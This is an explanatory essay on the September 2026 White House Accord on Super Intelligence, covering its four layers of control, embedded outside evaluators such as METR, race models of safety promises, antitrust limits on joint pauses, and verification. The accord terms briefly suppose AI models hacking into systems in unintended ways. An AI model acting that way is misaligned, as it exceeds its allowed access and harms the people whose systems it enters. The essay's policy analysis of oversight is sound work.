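On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The agreement is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The conservative outlet The Western Journal, in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, quotes its main terms. Each company promises four layers of control:

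- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop it from hacking into systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

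The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord doesn't establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method. One company's auditor could therefore approve controls that another's would reject.

None of the four layers sets a capability at which companies must stop, or a penalty for breaking the agreement. The promises don't depend on what rivals do either, since each signatory commits to the controls for its own models. If one company abandoned its audits, the others would still have the same obligations and no agreed way to respond. Gan's model also suggests that the Accord won't slow the race, though it could still reduce risk.

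Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, show why the missing penalty could matter. In their model, two teams race for a prize, and each can take precautions or skip them to go faster. Before the race, they can promise each other to take precautions. One strategy is to make that promise, take precautions if the other team promises too, skip them if it doesn't, and penalise a team that breaks its promise by slowing it down.

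Suppose that skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, and that skipping them throughout the race carries a risk of disaster between 33% and 78%. Teams then tend to skip precautions, even though they would do better if all of them were careful. In that range, promises backed by penalties improved safety significantly more than punishment alone. When the risk was lower and speed was better for everyone, teams could avoid punishment by refusing to promise anything.

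These results depend on teams seeing a broken promise after one round and being able to slow the team that broke it. An AI company has no lawful way to slow a rival's research directly, so a regulator or a large customer would probably have to impose the penalty. The model also assumes, like some other race models, that a disaster harms only the team that took the risk.

### What was in place by December

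Embedded evaluation at Anthropic had made the most progress. On October 15 the company announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing the redacted material.

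Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The companies also choose their own evaluators, which some experts think threatens the evaluators' independence.

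OpenAI was further behind. In mid-October, UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* still described OpenAI's version as a promise. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI did publish figures in November showing how its pretraining had improved over time, and proposed that other companies do the same to pace development. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the figures measure perplexity, which falls as the model's predictions improve.

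If every company published these perplexity figures, each could see whether the others were speeding up. But perplexity depends on the text used for the test, so the companies would all need to use the same text. Perplexity also wouldn't show what a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining, so a company could report slow progress in pretraining while its models quickly got better at hacking.

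None of these measures commits the companies to slow down together. Anthropic's delay in training and its 14-day wait before using a new model to help build the next one are both unilateral.

### OpenAI's promise to assist another project

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

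Felstead quoted the promise as OpenAI's position in November 2025. OpenAI appears never to have invoked it, and it is unclear whether the company still considers itself bound by it.

OpenAI's promise to assist a "safety-conscious" rival doesn't cover one that is more capable but less safe. Assisting such a rival might help a careless project reach AGI sooner. The promise would make more sense if OpenAI fell behind a more careful company, but OpenAI would still have to decide that the other company was more careful and about to succeed. That is hard to judge when the lead changes every few weeks.

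A company facing a less safe rival could offer it help only with safety. It could share its filters or tests if the rival promised to use them before its next release. This would improve the rival's protections without making its model more capable, and might also make the rival more willing to join a pause.

### What competition law allows

Competition law usually forbids agreements to "stop competing". In the United States, companies can't make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint pause is an agreement between competitors to supply less. The four main dangers Felstead identifies are restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets and sharing commercially sensitive information.

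| Agreement between rivals | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports or alignment methods | Lower | It improves products without limiting who sells what |
| Testing each other's models | Lower | The companies still decide separately what to release |
| Setting common safety standards | Moderate | The standards may shut out smaller competitors |
| Exchanging launch dates and training plans | High | The information helps rivals coordinate |
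| Pausing training or releases together | High | Customers get fewer or later products |
| Dividing up customers or fixing prices | Very high | It removes competition directly |

Good intentions don't necessarily protect the companies from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. A safety pause with a narrow purpose and a fixed end would be easier to defend than a general ban on bidding, but a company's lawyers could still reasonably worry about it.

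Even making the offer in public carries some legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts. Its chief executive had used a call with analysts to say that the company would compete less aggressively if its main rival did too. An offer about safety is much easier to justify than one about prices, but it should not mention customers, prices or market share.

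Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case could deter useful cooperation, even if the companies would win. In 2024, the US authorities withdrew guidelines from 2000 that explained how competitors could work together. Anthropic asked for guidance on safety cooperation the same year.

Felstead proposes new laws modelled on existing ones for information sharing and joint research, along with clearer guidance from regulators. One existing law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research and limits damages for companies that notify the authorities. Such protection would suit shared safety tests better than a pause, since a law written for joint development doesn't obviously cover an agreement to stop. A developer can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan.

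Government encouragement alone probably wouldn't make a joint pause legal, so the president's signature on the Accord offers little protection. A law that imposed the same wait on every company would make it legal, and companies are generally free to lobby for one together. Amodei proposed rules of this kind in November. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wants developers to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The regulator could extend the wait, and it could block training or deployment if a model's protections didn't match its capabilities.

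### Developers outside the agreement

A law or agreement in the United States wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Neither government welcomed Amodei's plan. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Because Amodei also wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, Chinese leaders may see an invitation to slow down as a demand to accept second place.

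American companies could still slow down for a while without losing their lead. If they advanced at half speed and Chinese companies didn't slow down, the average lead of seven months that Epoch AI found would last 14 months, and a four-month lead would last eight. It could last longer if Chinese developers depend partly on copying American advances. The agreement could also end automatically if a developer outside it came within, say, two months of the leaders.

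A single open-weight model with weak safeguards, released by a developer that hasn't joined, can undo much of an agreement about misuse, but an agreement about misalignment is worth having even if some developers don't join.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States could provoke the race it fears. They recommend that the United States improve safety on its own and with China. After a summit in September, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but doesn't let either government check whether the other has slowed down.

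### Protection for the leaders

Companies that agree to slow down may also be protecting their own position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he notes that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares when it called for a slowdown, and he objects to letting the industry police itself.

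Amodei accepts that self-regulation isn't enough. His proposals apply only to companies with models at or near the frontier, and he wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they follow the new rules. He also wants states to be able to pass stricter laws in most areas. These limits should reduce the burden on small companies and the protection that the rules give large ones.

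Under an agreement to hold back, a start-up that reached the frontier would still have to pay for audits and evaluators before it had the leaders' revenue. The agreement would be easier to defend if it limited only the dangerous work and left companies free to compete on price and ordinary features. A government body should also set the capability threshold above which the limits apply, because the leaders could otherwise place it just above their own models and just below a challenger's next one.

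### Promises nobody can check

Outsiders can verify little about Anthropic's latest delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date for the training run, and that Anthropic decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. But the company mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on October 26. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something.

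Embedded evaluators are the best available way to check whether companies keep their promises to hold back. If they can see how a company is using its computers, they can tell whether a large training run has started without knowing the model's architecture. They could compare the company's original plan with what happened and publish only whether it kept its promise. Competitors then wouldn't see each other's schedules, which would raise antitrust concerns. But the evaluators would need the same access at every member company, and a right to publish that the company couldn't withdraw after a bad report.

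The companies could start with a small promise, to learn whether they can keep and verify it before they have to rely on a larger one. Anthropic could offer to extend its 14-day wait to 60 days if OpenAI and Google adopted the same rule, with METR or another evaluator checking all three. If one of them broke the rule, the others could return to 14 days. A lawyer would have to approve the arrangement.
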